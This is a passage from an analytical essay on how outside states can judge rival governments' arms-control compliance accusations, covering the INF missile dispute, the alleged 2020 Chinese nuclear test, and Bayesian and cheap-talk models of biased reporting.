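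The boycott still disadvantaged third states. SWP's analysts had argued that both sides' charges could be checked cooperatively through exchanges of flight data, on-site demonstrations and observation of test flights. They preferred a multilateral process that included the countries where such missiles might be based. The Geneva offer was a possible starting point, although Russia might have staged the demonstration with a modified missile. By insisting on the missile's destruction, the United States removed the main way other countries could have seen evidence for its finding.

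The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of the banned range, but ended it in August 2025, citing American plans to base such weapons abroad, including in Germany. *Zur Dokumentation* (Augen geradeaus!, 2025) reproduces the announcement. Neither the moratorium nor its end helps to establish the range of the 9M729, because Russia had always maintained that the missile was legal and so did not count it under the moratorium. Better evidence may come from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but radar tracks and wreckage from a flight of more than 500 kilometres would be physical evidence that other governments could examine.

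### The charges against the United States

Russia answered the American finding with three accusations of its own. As SWP observed, the United States accused Russia of acting in secret, while Russia mostly accused the United States of openly doing things that the treaty, on Russia's reading, did not allow. A foreign lawyer could therefore assess much of the Russian case using the treaty text and published descriptions of American equipment.

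Russia claimed that long-range American combat drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States replied that drones, unlike cruise missiles, can return and fly again. Russia also objected to the target missiles that the United States fires to test its missile defences, some of which contain motors or guidance systems from old missiles that the treaty had abolished. The United States answered that the treaty expressly allowed the reuse of these parts, provided that nobody tested or adapted the resulting missile to deliver a weapon. It added that the commission had dealt with both complaints in 2003, and that Russia did not revive them until it faced an accusation itself. That timing suggests that Russia wanted something to bargain with, but it does not show that the complaints were wrong.

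Russia's most substantial charge concerned the Mark 41, a set of vertical launch tubes. American warships use it to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States had installed a version on land at Deveselu in Romania for defensive interceptors. The INF Treaty allowed Tomahawks at sea, but a land-based launcher that could fire them would arguably violate the treaty and would put targets in Russia within reach.

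The United States argued that the treaty prohibited launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles and that no Mark 41 had ever launched one. It also said the land version had different electronics and software and could fire only interceptors. Witnesses told the British committee that Russia's charge made little military sense, since Russia could easily destroy a fixed launcher at a known site and American ships could already reach the same targets. One witness pointed out that the United States had to notify Romania of any change to the interceptors or the launch facility. This gave a second government, though an American ally, some knowledge of what the tubes contained.

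The committee dismissed the Russian charges as "spurious". The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung accepted the American finding against Russia but considered at least one of the Russian charges reasonably plausible. Outsiders could check every part of the American defence from public documents except the argument about software. In 2024, German opposition members asked whether their government had verified the American statements about the missing software and fire-control equipment, and the government answered that it had no reason to doubt them. At least one major ally therefore seems to have been relying on Washington's word when NATO declared in December 2018 that the United States had always complied.

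Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a Mark 41 launcher to test-fire a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. The test showed that the launcher could fire a cruise missile from land, so Russia's concern had some technical basis. However, the test did not show that the installation in Romania could do the same.

Inspections could have narrowed this dispute too. The British committee worried that letting Russia inspect the Mark 41 in return for access to the 9M729 would make Russia's charges seem more credible, but thought the idea worth exploring. According to the German opposition members' question, the United States raised the possibility of such reciprocal inspections in January 2022, three years after it had turned down Russia's offer and a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

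### When accused states publish their own accusations

Russia had answered American compliance reports with accusations before. In 2010 it published a list of alleged American breaches, and the Foreign Ministry has since issued similar lists. Kimball reports that in April 2020, when the State Department questioned Russia's conduct on nuclear testing, Ryabkov denied any breach and suggested that the United States might be putting its Nevada test site on high alert.

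China tends to criticise American policy rather than issue findings about particular obligations. It has denied the American charge that it tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. When the April 2020 compliance report raised concerns about China's test site, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that China remained committed to its moratorium. He also pointed out that the United States had declared it would not seek to ratify the test ban treaty and would resume underground explosions if necessary.

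Zhao's reply did not help outsiders judge what China was doing at Lop Nur, but it drew attention to possible future conduct, which the compliance report is not designed to cover. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. By early December his officials had still not explained what that meant. A third state that had dismissed Zhao's warning as a diversion would have missed something useful about American intentions.

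China's fullest recent statement is the arms control white paper it published on 27 November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) reports that the white paper criticizes the United States extensively, including by charging that Washington seeks "absolute strategic superiority" and plans to station intermediate-range missiles in Asia and Europe. Both charges are complaints about policy. No treaty has banned such missiles since 2019, so a third state can learn about American plans from the second charge but can't treat it as evidence of a breach.

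Conflicting government reports cancel each other out only for a reader who gives them equal weight and believes neither. That may be the best anyone can do when one government alleges a secret act and the other simply denies it. Coats's and Ryabkov's accounts of the 9M729 missile's range were incompatible and gave a neutral government no flight data, so it had to look elsewhere, for instance to the Dutch. The exchange over the Mark 41 launcher was more productive, because Russia's complaint led the United States to explain how the land version differed from the naval one, and critics could then ask whether anyone had checked that explanation.

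The publications also fill some of each other's gaps, since governments describe a rival's conduct more fully than their own. The American compliance report finds no fault with the United States. The Chinese white paper discusses American missiles at length but barely explains why China has been expanding its own nuclear force, which the Pentagon estimates at around 600 warheads.

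## Testing a published accusation: the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

In February 2026 the United States made an accusation specific enough for outsiders to test. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed body of about 65 countries that meets in Geneva, that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

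DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, gave a date for the alleged explosion and a method of concealment but no evidence. He said China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which weakens the seismic waves from a blast. He also said that China had been preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. He did not say how large the 2020 test had been, though some later accounts attributed those yields to it.

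His colleague Christopher Yeaw supplied details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude of about 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later, in Geneva, he made the weaker claim that it was a "probable explosion", according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing paper by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira from a Vienna research centre, reports that he also acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments, and that he believed "more will be coming".

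The Makanchi station belongs to the International Monitoring System, the worldwide network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), so seismologists outside the American government could examine the same recording. In eleven days, American officials had moved from the "described conduct" level of the disclosure scale to its highest level, raw data.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

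An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. Much of its seismic energy goes into compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Compressional waves travel faster, so a seismometer records them first, and a seismologist can compare the sizes of the two. Strong compressional waves followed by weak shear waves suggest an explosion.

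The method works much better with several stations than with one. An earthquake sends out waves unevenly, so a station in a direction where the shear waves are weak will record something that resembles an explosion. Data from stations on other sides of the source would distinguish the two and locate the source more precisely.

Even an excellent recording would not show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical blast of the same size shakes the ground similarly. Mining blasts are easier to recognise, since engineers usually fire many charges in quick succession. That is presumably why Yeaw stressed that the signal indicated a "single fire explosion". Radioactive gas or particles would be direct proof of a nuclear test, but nobody has announced finding any, according to Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis for a Japanese foreign policy institute.

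The 2020 signal is also harder to assess because it was weak. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that it looked more like earlier earthquakes in the region than like China's past nuclear tests. Ground motion increases tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so the 2020 event shook the ground about a hundred times less than the one they studied. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake education group, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. Yeaw said he based his judgment on comparisons with "historic explosions and earthquakes", but if those explosions were Chinese, they were far larger than the 2020 event.

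Seismologists can still use old recordings from a test site to search new data for signals of the same shape. The Arms Control Association cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that this might allow the network to detect explosions of a few tons at known sites. But detecting a signal is easier than identifying its cause. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish analysis, the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997.

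### How a cavity hides a test

When a nuclear device explodes in tightly packed rock, it crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the same device explodes in a large underground cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them with less force. A distant seismometer then records what looks like a much smaller explosion. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the recording.

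A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, gives the highest factor on record as 70, for a test in a salt dome, and puts the factor for other rock at 20 to 40. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on experiments with chemical explosives.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, put the 2020 event at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, as Osugi reports. If it was a decoupled explosion, its true yield depends heavily on where it took place:

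| Type of cavity | Decoupling factor | True yield if the recording suggests 3 to 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in a salt dome | up to 70 | up to 210–1,050 tonnes |

Analysts disagree about which row applies. The Arms Control Association notes that China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or other rock. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez for the think tank CSIS, describes the site as built into a salt lake and therefore well suited to decoupling. But salt at the surface would not help much without thick salt deep underground, like the Mississippi salt dome where the United States ran a decoupling test.

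Decoupling is also hard to do well. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-ton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so a 300-ton test would need a radius of about 13 metres, and miners would have to remove about 10,000 cubic metres of rock. Kitov warns that in hard rock, vaporised material might seep to the surface through cracks and reveal a test that seismometers had missed. The National Academies also said that a country could not know beforehand how well its cavity would muffle the blast.

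The large yields in the table can mislead. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) starts from an estimate of 10 tons, which it attributes to the State Department, and multiplies it by 20 to 40 on the assumption that China muffled the explosion. It argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the experiments that the test ban allows are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the muffling is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the estimate stays at about 10 tons, if the event was an explosion at all. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*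 notes that Yeaw himself called the yield unclear.

### What outsiders found

Before Yeaw gave the exact minute of the alleged test, outside analysts who looked for it found no evidence of it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of an explosion near the test site in that day's public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez, working from DiNanno's speech, searched several databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event some 200 kilometres away, which they thought unlikely to be related. They also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They considered the comparison inconclusive because Lop Nur is large and a well-hidden test might leave nothing visible from above. China could also have dug a cavity well before March.

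The CTBTO's first response sounded like a rebuttal. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd (2026) said that at 9:18 the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". He explained that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, and that these events were so far below that level that nobody could confidently assess their cause from its data alone.

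Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation's first statement did not mention the two events, and suspects that the organisation had some contact with Washington before the second. A simpler explanation is possible. Floyd's first statement addressed reported tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", the size DiNanno gave for the tests China was preparing. The network had recorded nothing that large. Once Yeaw gave an exact time, the organisation's analysts knew where in the recording to look for something much smaller.

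NORSAR also found a small signal at 9:18. According to the Arms Control Association, NORSAR found that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which "can be consistent with explosive sources", but warned that earthquakes can look similar, especially in data from a single station. It could neither confirm nor refute that a nuclear test had taken place.

These checks were independent, since the American government does not control the station. But NORSAR, like Yeaw, relied on data from Makanchi, and Osugi reports that NORSAR knew of no other station that had detected the events. NORSAR's analysis confirms that Yeaw described a real recording, but adds little about whether he interpreted it correctly. SWP writes that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but does not name them.

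The location is a problem for the American account. Yeaw placed the event at Lop Nur, but Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, puts the coordinates that Floyd published for the two events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the former test site. The coordinates are also about 60 kilometres apart. SWP takes the second event to be the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion, which would have happened in the same place, so either that interpretation or the coordinates must be wrong. With so little data, the coordinates could easily be wrong, and NORSAR said that it could not pin down the location. But if the location is that uncertain, the recording cannot show that the event happened at the test site.

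Kitov looked for small events that the network's official bulletin had missed. He ran an automatic search of the data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those of 76 known events in the region. The bulletin listed only one event there, at 10:38 on 22 June, probably the one that Rodgers and Bermudez found. Kitov's search found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Analysts would have to review each event before accepting it. Still, if small events are this common in the area, a station's recording of one on 22 June is by itself weak evidence of a test. The American case depends on the shape of the signal and on whatever else American intelligence knows.

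Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can find out much more. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers whose data are mostly closed to foreigners, and that Chinese seismologists "surely" have what is needed. American officials may hold intercepted conversations or air samples, but have not said so. The test ban treaty provides for inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the treaty's negotiators never meant the monitoring network to work alone, and included inspections and formal consultations precisely to deal with disputes over very small explosions.

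The United States named a minute and a station, which gave others specific details to debate. Within two days of Yeaw's talk, the discussion had moved from whether anyone had recorded anything to what had caused the signal and where, but it has made little progress since. In August, SWP was inclined to take the accusation seriously but still called the evidence inconclusive.

### Five editions without a test

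A third state that relied on the compliance report would not have learned of the alleged test. The full 2020 edition came out the day after the alleged test and covered earlier conduct, and none of the five editions from 2021 to 2025 reported a test.

Secrecy does not fully explain the omission. The recording came from an international station, so mentioning it would not have exposed an American source. Another source may have told American analysts which minute to examine, and protecting that source would have been a good reason for silence. Or the analysts may have changed their minds later. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that between 2021 and 2023 the United States carried out experiments with conventional explosives to learn what hidden low-yield tests look like, and suggest that the results may have helped it interpret the older data. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment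 aimed at improving ability to detect* that the United States ran another such experiment on 30 September 2026, aimed at detecting decoupled explosions.

If the accusation is true, the compliance report's silence misled anyone who found it reassuring, as with the Russian missile before 2014. If it is false, the report's drafters were more careful than the officials who later spoke in Geneva. Rusten expected the 2026 edition to contain the new accusation, which would have shown what grade the department would give it, but no such edition has appeared.

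### China's denial and the question of motive

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. On 23 February Shen Jian, the Chinese ambassador in Geneva, repeated both points and said that China had "never" engaged in activities that violate the test ban treaty, according to AP. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China's denial did not address the seismic events, although two foreign organisations had confirmed them by then.

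Shen's denial might be sincere even if China conducted what the United States would call a very small test. Lewis told Michigan Public that China and Russia may believe the treaty permits small nuclear chain reactions, which the American zero-yield standard forbids. That reading would be harder to defend for an explosion of several hundred tons.

China's charge of a pretext has some support in DiNanno's own speech. He introduced the accusation to explain what President Trump had meant when he ordered testing "on an equal basis" the previous October. Yeaw made the same connection at the Hudson Institute. Jewish World Review quotes him as saying that the United States would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage", and he urged Beijing to "come clean". The administration was therefore using the alleged test to justify a policy it had already announced. That gives a third state reason to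 examine the claim closely, but the administration may still have good grounds for it.

US policy was less clear than China suggested. Within days of Trump's order, the US energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and the September 2026 experiment used only chemical explosives. But Rusten thought in February that the administration had not settled the matter.

American officials also criticised China's lack of openness. Yeaw said that Beijing had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada test site. SWP adds that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, and that China and Russia declined. SWP goes too far in concluding that if China does not respond openly, there will be strong grounds for believing that the test took place, because a government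 that routinely keeps its seismic data and test site closed would behave the same way whether the accusation was true or false. Secrecy still hurts China if the event was an earthquake or a mining blast, since its own seismologists could probably show that it was.

PISM noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. Analysts in allied countries differed. Osugi did not find it entirely clear why the United States was so confident on seismic evidence alone. SWP wanted Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously and work with other Europeans on an assessment of their own.

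### How uncommitted states responded

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, responded to what the United States had said about its own plans. In a working paper for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it expressed "deep concern over recent public pronouncements and preparations" that suggested a resumption of nuclear testing, and condemned any move towards it. The group repeated this wording in a statement to the conference, and in another statement it called on all countries to stop testing and reaffirm their moratoriums. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira read the working paper as criticism of the United States. Before the conference, they wrote that the group was "certain not to criticize China based on US claims".

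One reason for the difference is that the Non-Aligned states could read Trump's announcement for themselves, whereas the claim of a Chinese test was an American inference from a faint signal. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the group was also reluctant to criticise Russia's open withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. Many members prefer not to take sides between the great powers, and some distrust the United States more than Russia or China. Their silence on the alleged Chinese test is therefore poor evidence of what they thought of the seismic data.

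American diplomacy had not made it easy for uncommitted governments to respond differently. In October 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 168 to 1 for a resolution supporting the test ban treaty. China voted in favour, and the United States cast the only vote against, its first ever on this annual resolution. The votes are not evidence about what happened at Lop Nur, but they made it harder for the United States to present its accusation to governments that cared about the ban as a defence of the treaty.

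The review conference opened in New York in late April, with about 130 countries taking part. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, made the accusation in one sentence: "China has even conducted yield-producing nuclear tests." He offered no new evidence, though two months earlier he had said he expected more evidence to come. He also said the United States had made proposals to China and Russia on nuclear testing and other subjects. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), the head of the Chinese delegation said the same day that China had "no interest" in the talks Washington was proposing.

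Most of the argument over testing concerned the future. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many delegations wanted stronger language on the test ban treaty than the first draft of the final document contained, while the United States called several elements of the draft's four paragraphs on testing "problematic". Pacific island states, which lived through decades of nuclear tests, expressed concern about testing in general. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, observed that the United States, despite being so vocal about testing, did not raise the risks of resuming it.

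Negotiators repeatedly weakened the text to keep agreement possible. Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* quotes a French analyst as saying that the late draft still covered the risk of resumed testing by Russia, China and the United States. That wording would have treated all three as countries that might test in future, without identifying any that had already done so. On 22 May the conference's president withheld the document because the delegations could not agree on Iran, so the member states adopted no common position on nuclear testing.

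## When an interested party's report should change an outsider's mind

A government that cannot tell whether China tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020 still has to decide how much more suspicious the American accusation should make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows what the answer depends on:

odds of cheating after the report = odds of cheating before it × likelihood ratio

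The odds that an accused state is cheating are the probability that it is cheating divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the report is if the state is cheating than if it is not. If a government would publish the same report either way, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's mind, however confident its wording.

Suppose a third state initially sees a 20 per cent chance that one party to an agreement is cheating, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The other party then publishes a report that either accuses it or clears it. A careful reporter might accuse 70 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of innocent states. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 70/5, or 14, which raises the odds to 3.5 and the probability to 78 per cent. It clears the other 30 per cent of cheats and 95 per cent of innocent states, so a clean report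 has a likelihood ratio of 30/95, or about 0.32, which lowers the odds to 0.08 and the probability to 7 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of reporter. All the rates are illustrative, because the record of past findings is too small and too skewed to estimate real ones.

| Reporter | Share of cheats it accuses | Share of innocent states it accuses | Probability of cheating after an accusation | Probability after a clean finding |
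|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Hostile | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Colluding | 10% | 2% | 56% | 19% |
| The state itself | 1% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The hostile reporter's accusation raises the probability that a state is cheating only to 33 per cent, because the reporter also accuses nearly half of innocent states. Its clean finding is more reassuring than any other reporter's, because it would have accused nine out of ten cheating states. For the same reason, the Trump administration's 2019 statement that Iran was not then doing key work on a nuclear device deserved extra weight.

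A clean finding from a hostile reporter is only slightly more reassuring than one from a careful reporter, and the difference depends on the form the hostility takes. Suppose a hostile government has the same evidence as the careful one but invents a charge in 42 per cent of the cases where its analysts find nothing. It will accuse about 83 per cent of cheats and 45 per cent of innocent states, and its clean finding will leave the probability of cheating at 7 per cent, the same as the careful reporter's. Inventing charges at random makes clean findings rarer but no more informative. Hostility makes them more reassuring only if it leads analysts to search harder or to accuse on weaker evidence.

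A colluding partner's clean finding barely moves the estimate, from 20 per cent to 19. Its accusation raises the estimate to only 56 per cent, even though accusing goes against its own interest. This figure depends heavily on the table's assumption that it accuses 2 per cent of innocent partners. If that share were 0.5 per cent, an accusation would raise the estimate to 83 per cent. But governments do sometimes fall out with a partner and look for a reason to leave an agreement, so false accusations between friends can't be ruled out.

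Outsiders learn almost nothing when a state judges its own conduct and finds no violation. If one cheat in a hundred confesses, the absence of a confession lowers the probability that the state is cheating from 20 per cent to 19.8. The American government's annual declaration that it has kept all its agreements is a finding of this kind, except where inspectors have confirmed it. An admission is much more informative because few innocent governments would make one, and Shevardnadze's in 1989 settled the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar. A partner's word may add little to the state's own, since the probability falls only to 18.5 per cent if the state and a colluding partner both declare that the state is complying.

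Two governments can read the same report correctly and still disagree. A careful reporter's accusation multiplies the odds that the charge is true by 14, so a government that began at 50 per cent should move to 93 per cent, and one that began at 5 per cent should move to 42 per cent. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. Warsaw and Brasília could therefore both sincerely ask for more disclosure, each expecting it to bring the other closer to its own position.

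### Biased advisers and cheap talk

The idea that a biased source can be useful comes from research on political advice. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes prefer those who lean one way, even if their advice is no easier to get. In his model, advisers recommend a course of action at fixed rates that favour one choice, much like the reporters in the table, so advice against an adviser's known bias is highly informative. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. The Dutch and German governments similarly went against their known preference in 2018, when they endorsed the finding that Russia had broken the INF Treaty although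 they wanted to keep the treaty.

Fixed rates are a simplification, because a real government chooses what to publish with its readers' reactions in mind. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows more than the receiver and prefers a somewhat different decision. They found that the sender will report only a broad range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

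Suppose a breach can have any severity from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the reporter wants outsiders to react as if it were 10 points worse than it is. If outsiders believed exact scores, the reporter would add 10 to each. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10, the reporter would add more, and the exact scores would become worthless.

Two broad grades can be credible, however. Suppose the reporter calls breaches below 30 "minor" and those above it "serious". Outsiders will assume the middle of each range and react as if the severity were 15 or 65. For a breach of exactly 30, the reporter would like a reaction of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. For every other breach, it does better by giving the honest grade. If the reporter's bias reaches 25 points, even two grades are not credible, and outsiders should ignore what it says. The State Department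 has legal reasons for its grades, but a foreign reader may still do well to trust the difference between "violation" and "compliance concern" more than any finer difference in wording.

Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending the message has no direct consequences for the sender and the message matters only if it changes what someone believes. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used the idea to work out when the parties to a conflict should believe a mediator. In his model, the mediator tells one side how willing the other is to fight. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to say "they will fight" whether or not it is true, because the warning may produce a concession. The listener knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who shares the listener's interests would not want a needless concession, so the listener can believe the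 same warning from that mediator.

Kydd's example of failure is the Falklands war of 1982. Alexander Haig, who was more sympathetic to Britain, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader that the British would fight, and the leader replied that they would not. The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, by contrast, Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo after a Russian envoy went to Belgrade for talks and Russian officials warned him to take a ground attack seriously. Kydd attributes the success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he also cites a counterargument that Russia's interests no longer matched Milosevic's.

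A government that mainly wants to keep an agreement alive, like a mediator who mainly wants peace, would like to report compliance whatever the truth, so nobody should rely on its report of compliance. Such a report is more credible when a breach would also endanger the government making it. When the United States said in its last reports on New START that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, Poland had some reason to believe it, because extra Russian warheads would have threatened the United States as well.

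Bias does not always help, though. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* examines mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other, which is closer to what a clean finding does. In his analysis, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one who cares only about cooperation. A credible mediator cares about the issue but holds moderate views, and wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias. The bias of the hostile rival in the table does not undermine its clean finding, because that finding helps a state the rival would rather harm.

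### What silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, which includes Sobel and Crawford's, the sender can say anything. In the other, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because the receiver can verify whatever is shown. The second family fits evidence such as seismic recordings and inspectors' measurements, and under its assumptions the receiver can infer much more from the sender's silence.

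*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explains why an interested party may disclose even unfavourable information, using the example of a salesman who holds test results about his product. A salesman with an excellent result shows it. Buyers therefore suspect that anyone who shows nothing has a worse one, so a salesman with a fairly good result has a reason to show his too. The same reasoning applies to each next best result in turn, until buyers assume that a silent salesman has a very bad one. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

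The argument requires that the salesman lose nothing by disclosing what he knows and that the buyer be able to tell when he is holding something back. Often neither condition holds for governments. Suppose a foreign reader thinks the evidence behind an American accusation is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that officials never publish weak evidence. If officials would publish strong evidence 90 per cent of the time, the probability that it is strong should fall from 50 per cent to 9 per cent when they publish none. If the need to protect sources meant they would publish it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability should fall only to 44 per cent. Likewise, an accused state's refusal to open its test site is strong evidence of guilt only if an innocent state would usually have agreed.

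*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is about company managers who keep quiet about their forecasts. Investors cannot be sure that a silent manager knows anything, so they cannot conclude from the silence that the news is bad. The same uncertainty weakens any inference from the five American compliance reports that did not mention a Chinese test.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each of the rest is no better than the worst he has seen. This is a good rule for reading papers like the American one on Ghouta, except that the strongest evidence may also be the most secret, and so left unpublished.

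People tend to be less suspicious of silence than they should be according to the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants could disclose or withhold private information and others had to guess what it was. Participants with unfavourable information withheld it, and many of those guessing were not sceptical enough unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of compliance reports seldom get such feedback, and for secret programmes it may come decades late.

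Some evidence suggests that governments withhold information to protect sources, and not merely as an excuse. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) found that states gave the IAEA more secret intelligence when it became better at protecting it. If they had only been hiding weak evidence, better protection should have made little difference. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* also describes what the United States lost by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A CIA study concluded the following year that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. The agency had an interest in saying so, but it said so in an internal memo, not as a public excuse.

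A government may also keep quiet about a violation because it thinks publicity would do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, examined thirteen cases of secret nuclear weapons programmes after 1967, counting Iraq before and after 1990 as two, and found that in five of them the United States had concealed what it knew. They argue that it did so when it expected the country to continue regardless and feared that others would respond by seeking nuclear weapons too. Some of these countries had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their programmes broke an international norm but no binding promise.

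Israel is the clearest example of concealment by agreement. By 1969 American officials believed that it had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it give the weapon up. In July President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." In September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. An Egyptian government that relied on American statements would have been trusting a party to the concealment. Many Arab leaders already suspected the truth, but the Americans hoped that some doubt would hold them back.

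The United States concealed programmes most often where neighbours had most reason to worry. It concealed five of the nine that Carnegie and Carson rate as a high regional threat, and none of the other four. If the careful reporter in the table hid five of every nine cheats it caught, the probability of cheating when it made no accusation would be 15 per cent instead of 7. For the general public, the probability may be higher still, because Carnegie and Carson count a case as publicised if American officials told other governments privately.

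An outsider usually cannot tell why a state stays silent. In 1978 the United States learned that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme, but kept the information to itself. Carnegie and Carson use the case in both of their accounts, once to illustrate the harm that exposing intelligence can do and once to illustrate concealment to prevent further proliferation.

### Adding an independent check

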